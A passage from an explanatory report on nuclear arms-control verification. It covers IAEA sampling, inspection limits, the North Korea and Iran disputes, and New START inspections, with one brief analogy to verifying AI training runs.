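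A state can also take a little from many containers instead of emptying a few. The agency therefore distinguishes three kinds of defect. A gross defect means that all or most of the declared material is missing from an item. With a partial defect, some substantial fraction remains. A bias defect is the removal of only a small fraction. For the store of 500 items, the numbers might be:

| Defect | Taken from each item | Items the state must falsify | Sample for 90% detection |
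|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | 2 kg | 4 | 219 |
| Partial | 1 kg | 8 | 126 |
| Bias | 0.1 kg | 80 | 15 |

A state that takes only 100 g from each item must falsify 80 of them. Inspectors then need to sample only a few items, but they must measure each one accurately enough to notice that 5 per cent is missing. A simple radiation check could confirm that a container holds plutonium but could not distinguish 2 kg from 1.9 kg.

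Inspectors don't know which method a state might choose, so they prepare for all three. They can give most of the 219 items a quick test, use a better instrument on some and reserve the most precise weighing and chemical analysis for a few. This saves money because they need the slowest measurements only for the form of cheating that falsifies the most items. The samples give a 90 per cent chance of detecting cheating only if the tests recognise every defect.

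### The cap on inspection effort

When the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, most governments thought the IAEA's existing inspection rules were too vague. A committee open to all IAEA members negotiated the model agreement in 1970 and 1971. West Germany and Japan had growing civil nuclear industries and worried that inspectors would interrupt production and expose industrial secrets. Their competitors in countries with nuclear weapons would not have to accept the same inspections.

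The IAEA's model agreement protects against these risks in several ways. The agency may request only the minimum information it needs, and it must examine especially sensitive plant designs on the state's premises if the state asks. A state can object to individual inspectors, although the governing board may act if repeated refusals impede inspections. The state can also ask for a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive process, so that inspectors can account for the material that enters and leaves without learning how the process works.

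During routine inspections, inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points" and examine the plant's records. These points are places that together give the agency the information it needs, such as the tank where an operator measures incoming plutonium. Before the two sides have agreed on these points, while inspectors are still checking a state's opening inventory, they may go anywhere that the inventory or their initial inspections indicate there is nuclear material. Once the points are in place, inspectors need a special inspection to go anywhere else, including neighboring buildings.

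Paragraph 80 of the model agreement also limits how much time inspectors may spend. It does not set a number of visits, as the test-ban negotiators had tried to do. It sets a maximum number of inspector-days a year, each being a day on which one inspector spends up to eight hours at a plant:

| Type of facility | Maximum routine inspection effort a year |
|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 inspector-days |
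| Other plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E inspector-days, but never less than 450 |
| Any other plant | 100 + 0.4 × E inspector-days |

E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is larger, measured in "effective kilograms". A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to at least 1 per cent, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so a tonne enriched to 4 per cent counts as 1.6 effective kilograms. Places with five effective kilograms or less may receive no more than one routine inspection a year.

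The formula allows more inspection of material that a state could more easily use in a weapon. A plant handling 800 kg of plutonium has a cap of 849 inspector-days. The cap is 420 for a fuel factory handling 500 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, although both plants handle 800 effective kilograms.

The cap on inspector-days at a plutonium plant grows with the square root of its stock, so larger plants have fewer inspector-days for each significant quantity. A plant with 400 kg has a cap of 600 inspector-days, or 12 for each significant quantity. At 1,600 kg the cap is 1,200, or six for each significant quantity, and at 6,400 kg it is 2,400, or three. Measurement error grows in proportion to the plutonium in the balance, so a larger loss could also go undetected at a larger plant.

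The cap also restricts continuous inspection at smaller plants. Keeping one inspector on site around the clock for a year takes 1,095 eight-hour shifts, which the formula allows only above about 1,330 kg of plutonium. It would cap a plant the size of Karlsruhe at 520 shifts. Ehinger and Johnson report that inspectors at Karlsruhe were on duty or on call at all hours and could follow the plant's work from paper charts that recorded conditions in its tanks.

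As in the conventional forces treaty, the limit on inspections depends partly on what the state declares, but hiding material lowers it less than under that treaty. If a state concealed a third of the plutonium at a plant whose limit was well above the minimum of 450 inspector-days, the limit would fall by about 18 per cent. A plant with 225 kg or less would keep its 450 inspector-days as long as it declared more than five effective kilograms.

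The agency must keep routine inspections to the minimum that does the job, even if the cap allows more. In setting the actual number of days, it considers the type of material, the reliability of the state's accounting and whether the state's accountants are independent of the plant's operator. A state with good accounts can therefore receive fewer inspections. It may ask for consultations if it thinks inspectors are concentrating unduly on particular plants. States wrote the formula into their own agreements. East Germany's agreement appeared in its official law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972).

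### Short-notice inspections

Under the model agreement, the agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice at most other places. It may make some routine inspections without notice, choosing them by random sampling. But where practicable, it must tell the state in advance the general periods when it expects to make announced and unannounced inspections.

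When inspections are predictable, a fuel factory may receive and ship material between two visits, so inspectors never see it. A state could also borrow containers from another plant to replace missing ones during a stocktaking, then return them. The agency can counter borrowing by inspecting both plants at once, but that requires more inspectors on the same day.

The IAEA developed short-notice random inspections for fuel factories to close these gaps. The operator sends details of receipts, production and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox, often every day. The agency picks inspection dates at random and gives little warning. Because the operator has already submitted its figures, it cannot correct them after learning that inspectors are coming. The agency can verify any shipment between plants in the country, including those that would have come and gone between scheduled visits.

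Suppose a factory works 250 days a year and has falsified shipments on site for 50 of them. Six inspections on random dates have about a 74 per cent chance of falling on at least one of those 50 days. If the operator knew the dates in advance, the chance could drop to zero, because the operator would schedule the shipments around the inspections. Inspectors who came on one of the 50 days would still have to select a falsified item to check.

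Operators of centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, considered the machines and their layout secret and did not want inspectors in the centrifuge halls. But a state could use the same machines to make highly enriched uranium. If it brought in undeclared uranium and removed the undeclared product, the accounts for declared material would still balance.

In the early 1980s, countries with centrifuge technology and the inspecting agencies agreed on a compromise called limited frequency unannounced access. It applies to plants that declare enrichment of 5 per cent or less. Inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls at short notice a limited number of times, with arrangements to protect the technology. They can look for changes to the equipment, measure radiation, take samples and check seals. The number of visits and what inspectors do depend on the plant's design.

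Access to the halls let inspectors check what the plant was doing, which they could not do through material accountancy. Short notice was important because it would leave an operator that had rearranged its pipes to make highly enriched uranium little time to change them back. The arrangement still covered only declared centrifuge plants, so a state could avoid it by building a secret one.

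## IAEA inspections when a declaration is doubted

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and declared its nuclear material, which IAEA inspectors checked about twice a year. They visited the strategic points that Iraq and the agency had agreed on and found the declared uranium in place. Most of it was at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. Iraqi scientists were using buildings there that the inspectors did not enter to develop machines for enriching undeclared uranium. Measuring the declared material more carefully would not have revealed this work, because none of that material was missing.

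Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, when the UN Security Council obliged Iraq to open any site they named. That June, Iraqi guards kept a team out of a military base and fired warning shots as lorries drove off with enrichment equipment. The inspectors photographed the lorries, and within two weeks Iraq admitted what they were carrying. Baker concludes that Iraq had nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, and that this failure persuaded governments to strengthen inspections. But the 1991 inspectors' powers came from ceasefire terms imposed on Iraq, and no other member of the treaty had accepted anything similar.

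The agency had one unused power to inspect beyond the strategic points, the special inspection. In February 1992 its 35-state board of governors confirmed that inspectors could use special inspections to look for undeclared material. The agency must first consult the state, which must agree to any extra access. If the state does not agree, the board can declare access "essential and urgent" and call on the state to provide it. North Korea tested this power a year later.

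### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not bring its inspection agreement into force until April 1992. In May it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, about a ninetieth of a significant quantity, at its Yongbyon nuclear centre. It said it had extracted the plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in 1990.

Inspectors could have confirmed North Korea's figure of 90 grams of plutonium by weighing it. They also tested its account of how it had made the plutonium, by wiping surfaces inside the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon with cloths and analysing the particles. Plutonium-241, one of the isotopes in plutonium, slowly decays into americium. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the reprocessing took place. About 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 has decayed after one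 year, 9 per cent after two and 14 per cent after three. The particles pointed to separate reprocessing campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The waste was also evidence against the declaration. Plutonium and the waste left over from producing it should contain the same mix of isotopes, but the samples from Yongbyon did not match. North Korea had probably made other plutonium and waste that it had not shown to the inspectors. They could not tell from the measurements whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

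American satellite photographs showed two places near the reprocessing plant that looked like waste stores. North Korea appeared to have hidden one of them under earth and newly planted trees. Samples of the waste could have helped the IAEA estimate how much plutonium North Korea had separated, but North Korea said that both places were military sites unconnected to its nuclear work.

On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's director general, formally requested a special inspection of the two sites. North Korea refused, objecting that the agency was relying on intelligence from a hostile country. The board looked at the photographs in a closed meeting, and on 25 February it gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty allows any member to leave on three months' notice if it believes extraordinary events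 have endangered its supreme interests.

On 1 April, 51 days after Blix's request, the board voted 28 to 2 to find North Korea in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. China and Libya voted against. In May the council called on North Korea to honour its agreement but imposed no sanctions. China, which could have vetoed the resolution, abstained. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect.

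Inspectors never sampled the two waste sites. In 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the remaining evidence of its past plutonium production. That October it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors and fuel oil. The deal put off the question of past production until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, which never happened. The agreement collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

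Inspectors used a few particles from a declared plant to show that North Korea's declaration was false, although the quantity of plutonium it had declared was tiny. The referral did not get inspectors into the waste sites, but the bargaining that followed stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, with inspectors there to confirm it.

### The Additional Protocol

After Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA's staff wanted a way to look beyond declared material without causing an international crisis with each visit. They introduced some changes under the existing agreements, including environmental sampling (the cloth wipes used at Yongbyon) at places inspectors could already enter. The other changes required new legal powers, which a committee of member states negotiated in 1996 and 1997. The board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997.

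The agency's staff and the United States pushed for broad powers. Germany, Japan and other countries with large civil nuclear industries resisted for much the same reasons as in 1971. They also expected to receive most of the extra visits, although few governments suspected them. The five nuclear-weapon states, which had no duty to accept visits, partly met this objection by promising to adopt protocols with measures of their own choosing.

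A state with a protocol must declare much more than its nuclear material. It lists every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, its factories for equipment such as centrifuge parts, and its exports of that equipment. It also reports research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material. Industrial countries wanted to protect commercial research, so they obtained a softer rule for work without government funding or involvement. The state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report such work, and only in sensitive fields such as enrichment and reprocessing.

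Inspectors can then ask for what the protocol calls complementary access. What they have to show beforehand depends on the place:

| Place | Grounds for access | If the state cannot provide access |
|---|---|---|
| Any building on a declared nuclear site | None needed; inspectors choose selectively to look for undeclared material | No substitute |
| Declared research centres and equipment factories elsewhere | A question about the declaration, or an inconsistency in it | The state must try to satisfy the agency by other means |
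| Any other place the agency names | The same, with environmental sampling as the first step | The state must try to offer sampling nearby or other means |

The agency must give at least 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already at a nuclear site can ask for access to another building there at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Under this rule, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the neighbouring buildings the same morning.

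Some of the agency's supporters also wanted sampling across whole regions, to detect traces from undiscovered plants. Other governments doubted that the method worked and worried about its cost and reach. The protocol therefore permits regional sampling only after the board has approved the technique and procedures. States with secret enrichment technology wanted to protect it, and the protocol lets any state ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, safety or information that could help others build weapons. Managed access must still let inspectors provide "credible assurance" that nothing undeclared is present.

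Governments that feared a second layer of routine inspections won another limit, which bars the agency from "mechanistically or systematically" seeking to verify the wider declarations. It cannot, for instance, work through every listed factory in turn or set a quota of visits to them. This spares honest states a great deal of work, but it means that nobody can calculate a detection probability for complementary access as they can for a store of plutonium. The limit also conflicts with the argument for a fixed inspection rate, since a state cannot be sure that inspectors will ever visit any given factory.

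Inspectors don't need a specific doubt to visit places on nuclear sites (first row of the table). If they had needed one everywhere, the clause could have made every visit an accusation. Baker finds that the agency investigates suspect places much more often in states with a protocol, because the political bar is lower. The agency still relies heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to decide where to look, so North Korea's 1993 complaint would apply to many later cases.

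Baker also found no known major failure, as of 2023, in countries that had both a full inspection agreement and a protocol. This record is encouraging, but it includes few known attempts to cheat, and governments can choose not to adopt a protocol. North Korea never had one in force. Iran applied one from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times during disputes over its nuclear programme.

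### From a question to the Security Council

A dispute normally begins when the agency asks the state to explain an inconsistency. Under the protocol, the agency must give the state this chance before drawing any conclusion, and usually before requesting access. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the agency, it can request complementary access or a special inspection.

If the state refuses, the director general reports to the board, which can demand action it considers essential and urgent. The state may take many disagreements to arbitration, but it must still meet the board's demand in the meantime. The board can then find the state in non-compliance, usually by a simple majority of those voting, and no member has a veto.

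Under the agency's statute, the board must call on a non-compliant state to correct the problem and must report the non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The board can also suspend the state's membership rights or cut off the agency's technical help. Only the Security Council or individual governments can impose economic sanctions. The statute sets no deadline for the report. The board reported North Korea on the day it found non-compliance, but waited almost 15 months to report Iran.

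### Iran before and after June 2025

In January 2020, while Iran was still applying the protocol, the agency asked for access to two of the places Iran had never declared. Iran refused for seven months and agreed only after the agency's board intervened. Inspectors then took samples, which contained uranium particles. Western officials suspect that such traces come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Iran says its programme has always been peaceful.

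On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance, without having to show that Iran was building a bomb. The reason was Iran's repeated failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared places, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an Iranian news site's Persian text of a later agency report.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. By the end of the month, the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. In early July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, although Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said that a state cannot suspend its agreement under any circumstances.

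Before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. This stock contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or just over ten significant quantities. The agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, but inspectors have not been able to check. By November 2026 they had not verified the material for 17 months, although the agency traditionally aims to check such material every month.

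Iran had also told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day of the board's finding. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing started. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* that they have never seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is. They have therefore been unable to check Iran's declaration of it.

For a time in 2025, access seemed to be returning. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September, and inspectors went back to many of the undamaged sites, according to Grossi's November statement to the board (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the board told Iran to account for its uranium and the bombed plants "without delay", and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day. A new war began on 28 February 2026, and since that month inspectors have worked only at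 the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

The board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight countries abstaining. Eight days later Russia and China vetoed an extension for the experts who monitored UN sanctions on Iran, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Western governments say they lawfully restored the old UN sanctions in 2025, but Russia and China say those sanctions have ended, so there are none to monitor.

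The council heard Grossi on 27 October, after voting 11 to 2 to put the matter on its agenda. Russia and China could not block that vote because the veto does not apply to procedural questions. In a report on 13 November, the agency said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency had found no proof of diversion either, and it suggested that Iran readmit inspectors in "incremental steps".

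Iran, Russia and China replied that inspections could resume fully only once the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had credible guarantees against new ones, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). Radio Farda's *تصویب قطعنامهٔ آژانس؛ «ایران درباره ذخایر اورانیوم و تأسیسات هسته‌ایش گزارش دهد»* (2025) reported that Iran also suspects the inspections are meant to assess the bomb damage. This is a real military concern, since an inspector's report on surviving uranium could guide the next strike. The concern explains less well why Iran has kept inspectors away from undamaged plants, many of which it opened to them in the autumn of 2025.

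### When the state still refuses

The IAEA cannot force its way into a site. Once a state has defied the board, the agency depends on the Security Council to apply pressure, which has worked when the council's permanent members agreed. After the board reported Iran in 2006, the council ordered it to halt some nuclear activities and imposed several rounds of sanctions when Iran did not comply, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In 2015, nine years after the referral, Iran accepted limits on its programme in exchange for relief from those sanctions. Other pressures and incentives contributed, but the referral gave the council a basis for acting. Grossi now says that the council's consensus on Iran "is gone", in an interview quoted by Iran Daily's *Global consensus on anti-Iran resolutions at UNSC 'gone'*.

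A guilty state will refuse an inspection if it expects the consequences of refusing to be milder than those of being found out. North Korea's refusal in 1993 brought no UN sanctions. When the IAEA board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in 2026, Iran had already been bombed and, in the Western view, sanctions had already returned, so the referral could threaten it with little more. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). An innocent state may also refuse, to protect military secrets or because it fears attack, so other governments cannot treat refusal as proof of a weapons programme.

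A state that refuses an inspection it is obliged to accept can also demand concessions for allowing it. North Korea postponed the inspection of its waste sites as part of a deal that brought it fuel and the promise of reactors. Iran's president said in September 2026 that his country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. The other side may still gain from such a bargain, as it did from the freeze at Yongbyon, but it makes concessions for access that the state already owed.

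Mayhew and colleagues recommend dealing with doubts early and in private, because governments find it hard to retreat from a public accusation. The IAEA spent months consulting with North Korea, and years consulting with Iran, before its board made its findings. Private talks can let a state correct a mistake, but they also give a dishonest state time to move or hide material.

The military strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants, but the IAEA now knows less about Iran's uranium than it did before the strikes. South Africa's experience suggests that inspectors could rebuild much of the record if Iran cooperated. After giving up its nuclear weapons, South Africa offered access "any time, anywhere", and the agency used it to reconstruct the programme's history and check that all weapons work had ended. But South Africa wanted inspectors to confirm that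 it had disarmed, and the IAEA's board cannot make another government want this by passing a resolution.

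## New START data exchanges and short-notice inspections

Under New START, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces without an international agency in between. Each country declared where its long-range missiles and bombers were and how many warheads they carried, and the other checked a small sample of those declarations. This arrangement is the closest historical case to declaring AI training runs and letting a verifier inspect a few of the records.

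Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. Each country had seven years to get down to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including empty launchers and bombers under repair. A launcher is a silo, a mobile launch vehicle or a tube on a submarine. A missile counts as deployed when it is in or on its launcher.

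### The INF Treaty and START I

Many of New START's procedures came from two earlier treaties. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors counted the declared missiles and watched the two countries destroy them. They could then make up to 20 short-notice visits a year, later reduced to 15 and then 10. They also permanently monitored the gates of one missile factory in each country. Since the treaty allowed no missiles of this kind, finding a single one would have proved a breach. The right to inspect ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States, relying on its own intelligence, accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

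START I, signed in 1991, limited long-range weapons instead of banning them, so inspectors had to check numbers. The treaty assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. A missile of a type assigned ten warheads added ten to the total even if it carried four, and inspectors could check only that it did not carry more than ten. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010), the United States reported more than 5,900 warheads under these rules in July 2009, although the Pentagon said it had deployed fewer than 2,200.

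New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. This made the figures more accurate, but two missiles of the same type could now carry different numbers of warheads, so inspectors who checked one could not be certain how many the next one carried. Bombers were an exception. Each deployed bomber counted as one warhead, because neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on bombers from day to day.

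### The shared database

Each country gave the other a full account of its forces within 45 days of the treaty taking effect and updated it every six months. The account listed the number and type of weapons at each base, their technical details and the base's location. Between updates, each country had to report most changes within five days, according to the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. For example, if a crew took a missile out of its silo for maintenance, the missile and the silo both counted as non-deployed, and their country notified the other so that it could correct its records.

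A country had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory, so that the other could watch by satellite, and 30 days' notice before starting to destroy or convert a weapon. The five-day rule did not apply to warhead numbers, which the countries updated only every six months. The database listed total warheads for each base, not the number on each missile.

Every missile and bomber also had a unique identifier, a serial number that its owner could choose but not later change. START I had recorded these numbers only for mobile missiles. Where a silo or canister hid a missile's number, the owner had to repeat it on the canister or near the launcher. The United States planned to use its bombers' existing tail numbers. Inspectors could then check that a missile was the one listed in the database for that base. A country with a secret stock of missiles would have had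 to give them false numbers to mix them into its declared force, and any number that did not match the database would have exposed the missile.

The exchanges also showed trends that each government would otherwise have had to estimate. Russia's declared warheads rose from 1,512 in April 2014 to 1,796 in September 2016, almost 250 above the treaty's upcoming limit. Some American analysts suspected that Russia meant to leave the treaty. Others replied that the limit did not apply until February 2018. By then, Russia had retired older missiles and declared 1,444 warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2021).

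### A Type One inspection

Type One inspections took place at bases with deployed weapons. To inspect a Russian missile base, the United States told Russia at least 32 hours ahead, without naming the base, that an inspection team of up to ten people would land at one of two agreed airports.

Within four hours of landing, the team leader stated in writing which base the team would inspect. Russia then had one hour to restrict activity there. Nobody could remove a missile, a mobile launcher or any container large enough to hold one, and crews could not open silo doors or start work on warheads. At a submarine base, missile submarines had to stay within five kilometres of the coast. Russia had to bring the team to the base within 24 hours after the base was named.

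Halting weapon movements at a base achieves little if most of its weapons are already elsewhere, so the escorts had to tell the inspection team's leader how many were present. If fewer than half of a base's land-based missiles were there, the inspectors could choose another base or go home without using up an inspection. The threshold was 30 per cent for submarine missiles and 70 per cent for bombers.

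At the base, the escorts held a briefing of up to an hour, in which they gave the team leader a written count of the warheads on each deployed missile. The team leader chose one missile to inspect only after receiving these counts. The sampling depended on this order because Russia could not change a missile's load after the team had named the base, and it had to commit to a figure for each missile before it knew which one the inspectors would open.

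A host that had understated a base's warheads in the database could still have given the true number at the briefing, but it would then have had to claim that it had added the extra warheads since the last data exchange.

The escorts next took the team to the missile. At a silo, the inspectors used a satellite navigation receiver to confirm the location and watched from within 50 metres as the crew opened the door. The crew could take off the missile's front section, which holds the warheads, and drive it to another building while inspectors kept the vehicle in sight. The inspectors first searched that building for spare warheads, then watched or sealed the exits while the crew prepared the front section out of their view.

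During this preparation, the crew could cover the warheads to hide their design, but the number of warheads had to remain clear. Each inspector could look for up to 15 minutes, from no more than five metres away, and compare the count with the figure from the briefing. If the crew said an object was not a warhead, they had to show this to the inspectors' satisfaction, and could choose to use a neutron detector to do so. The inspectors therefore learned how many warheads the missile carried but very little about the warheads themselves.

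The team could also pick one launcher that the host had declared empty and look inside. If it held a missile, they could count its warheads too. They checked the spare missiles at the base against the database and read their identifiers. At an air base, they could choose up to three bombers and check them for nuclear weapons. Both sides signed a factual report in English and Russian, and either could add comments on anything unresolved.

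### Type Two inspections

Type Two inspections mostly covered places without deployed missiles, such as storage sites, repair plants, test ranges and former bases. Inspectors counted spare missiles and mobile launchers, read the identifiers and looked for anything missing from the database. They also confirmed that the other country had destroyed or converted the weapons it no longer counted. A country scrapping solid-fuelled missiles had to collect the remains at the site twice a year so that inspectors could see at least half of the year's total in two visits.

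Neither type of inspection covered places that the host had never declared, though inspectors could look for undeclared weapons at declared bases. START I had let inspectors visit three listed suspect sites in each country, but New START dropped the list and had no challenge inspections.

### Eighteen inspections instead of 28

New START allowed each country ten Type One and eight Type Two inspections a year, compared with 28 short-notice inspections under START I. The number fell partly because a Type One inspection combined two visits that were separate under START I, one to check a base's inventory and one to look at the warheads on a missile. Counting each Type One inspection as two brings the total back to 28. START I had also allowed ten warhead inspections a year, so the number of missiles that inspectors could open did not fall.

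New START also covered fewer sites. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted 35 in Russia in 2010, compared with about 70 in Russia and other former Soviet republics under START I. The 28 inspections allowed each year under START I could reach at most 40 per cent of those sites, while the 18 allowed under New START could reach about half.

The critics had a stronger case on two other changes. Under START I, American monitors at Votkinsk had counted Russia's mobile missiles as they left the assembly plant. President George W. Bush's administration agreed to end this monitoring, and Russia refused to restore it in the New START talks. The two countries had also shared telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight, from every test. New START allowed them to exchange it for up to five launches a year, and in practice they did so for one a year. In 2020, Marshall Billingslea, the Trump administration's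 arms-control envoy, was still calling for stronger provisions on inspections and telemetry.

Without monitoring at Votkinsk, it was harder to check that Russia's list of missiles was complete. Inspectors could compare the missiles they saw with the list, but they no longer had their own count of the mobile missiles Russia had built. The practical risk was smaller than it had been in the Cold War. The Soviet Union had produced dozens of missiles a year in the 1980s, while Russia was adding fewer than ten, and one American monitor said months could pass without a missile to inspect. Hidden missiles would also have needed launchers, which counted towards the limit of 800.

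The loss of telemetry mattered less under New START because its inspectors counted warheads directly. START I had relied on telemetry partly to establish how many warheads each type of missile could carry.

### What ten missiles a year could show

Each country could open at most ten missiles a year. If a tenth of the other side's missiles carried more warheads than declared, and the inspectors chose ten at random, they had about a 65 per cent chance of opening at least one overloaded missile. If only one missile in a hundred was overloaded, the chance was about 10 per cent.

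Visits to air bases came out of the same quota, so three of them would have left only seven missiles. On the other hand, missiles that stayed overloaded for several years would have faced inspection every year:

| Share of missiles overloaded | Seven missiles opened | Ten missiles (one full year) | 30 missiles (three full years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 65% | 96% |
| 5% | 30% | 40% | 79% |
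| 1% | 7% | 10% | 26% |

Inspectors chose sites deliberately rather than at random. They could go to the bases that their intelligence services distrusted, which would have improved their chances of finding a violation. A host could have used the 32 hours' notice to send a submarine with overloaded missiles to sea, though the submarine would have had to return eventually.

Sampled inspections were most likely to detect the violations that mattered most. A country with 400 missiles that put three extra warheads on each of 40 would gain 120 warheads, or 8 per cent of the limit, and run a 65 per cent risk of discovery each year. If it overloaded only four missiles, inspectors would probably miss them, but it would gain just 12 warheads, less than 1 per cent of the limit.

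### Satellites and the cost of exposure

A small sample was also acceptable because the two countries did much of their counting by satellite, one of the "national technical means" the treaty protected. Neither country could interfere with the other's satellites, for instance by jamming or blinding them, or conceal its weapons in a way that impeded them. The treaty still allowed ordinary shelters and covering practices at missile bases.

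Satellites could count silos, submarines and bombers, and could help detect construction of a new base. They could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so the treaty needed inspectors to check that. The notifications made the satellites more useful because analysts knew when and where to look. A missile moved without notification would have been suspicious in itself.

The consequences of being caught gave each country another reason not to cheat. If American inspectors had counted six warheads on a missile that Russia had just listed with three, Russia could not have blamed measurement error, as the operator of a plutonium plant can. The United States could have left the treaty and added warheads to its own missiles, many of which had room for more.

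In the simple model of deterrence, a 10 per cent chance of detection deters a party only if the loss from getting caught is more than nine times the gain from cheating. At 65 per cent, a loss of just over half the gain is enough. Ten inspections would probably miss a few extra warheads, but these offered little gain, so even a low chance of discovery may have been enough to deter a party from adding them.

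It is hard to establish whether the inspections deterred violations. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States had never publicly questioned Russia's compliance as of January 2021. But Russia declared only 1,537 warheads when the treaty took effect, already below the limit that would apply seven years later, so it may have had little wish to exceed that limit.

### The Bilateral Consultative Commission

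Disputes went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where American and Russian officials met in private. It met at least twice a year unless both countries agreed otherwise. Either country could call a meeting and raise any question about the treaty. The commission could also agree on technical changes to the inspection rules without a formal amendment. It had no outside referee and could decide nothing unless both countries agreed.

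The commission worked for routine problems. In January 2016 the State Department reported that it had raised questions with Russia in the commission and through diplomats, and it still certified that Russia was complying. The commission had less success with a Russian complaint about how the United States had met the treaty's limits.

The United States had converted some submarine launch tubes and B-52H bombers so that they could no longer launch or carry nuclear weapons, and had stopped counting them. Russia said it could not confirm that the changes were permanent. Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026), from a Russian state news outlet, puts the excess at 101, including 56 tubes for Trident II missiles and 41 bombers. The other four were silos that the United States had reclassified as training silos. The United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers in 2018, which was the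 treaty limit, so by Russia's count it had 901, or 13 per cent too many.

Russia could ask for a demonstration of the American conversion method but had no right to demand a different one. Its inspectors could later check that the United States had not reversed the changes. They could confirm that a tube was unable to launch a missile that day, but they were less able to judge how quickly a shipyard could restore it, which was Russia's real concern. The negotiators could have avoided much of this argument by agreeing beforehand on how permanent a conversion had to be and who would judge it.

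The commission had no more power over new kinds of weapons. Either country could ask whether the treaty's limits covered a new weapon, but its owner could deploy it while they discussed the question.

### From the 2020 pause to expiry

The United States and Russia each used all 18 of their annual inspections for nine years, even after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Each carried out two more in early 2020 before the coronavirus pandemic stopped them, for a total of 164 each, or 328 together. By April 2020 they had also exchanged 19,852 notifications, about six a day, or 60 for every inspection.

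The United States and Russia initially suspended inspections until 1 May 2020 but never resumed them. In February 2021 they extended the treaty by five years, the longest extension it allowed, and continued to exchange data. Both governments now had to agree to restart inspections, and relations collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That August, as the United States sought to resume inspections, Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt. It said that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its inspectors from working in the United States.

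The treaty allowed exemptions from inspection in exceptional circumstances. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* gives the examples of an air base supporting a military operation and a site damaged in a natural disaster, and says the two countries agreed that exemptions should be infrequent. Russia used the clause to close every site at once. The treaty let the host decide when to invoke the exemption, and the United States could only protest.

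The commission was due to discuss the problem in Cairo in November 2022, but Russia postponed the meeting. In *New New START or New Finish?*, a podcast episode from that month, Lewis and Stein (2022) asked how on-site inspections could take place during a conventional war. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing American violations, and stopped providing data. The United States then withheld its own data. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits.

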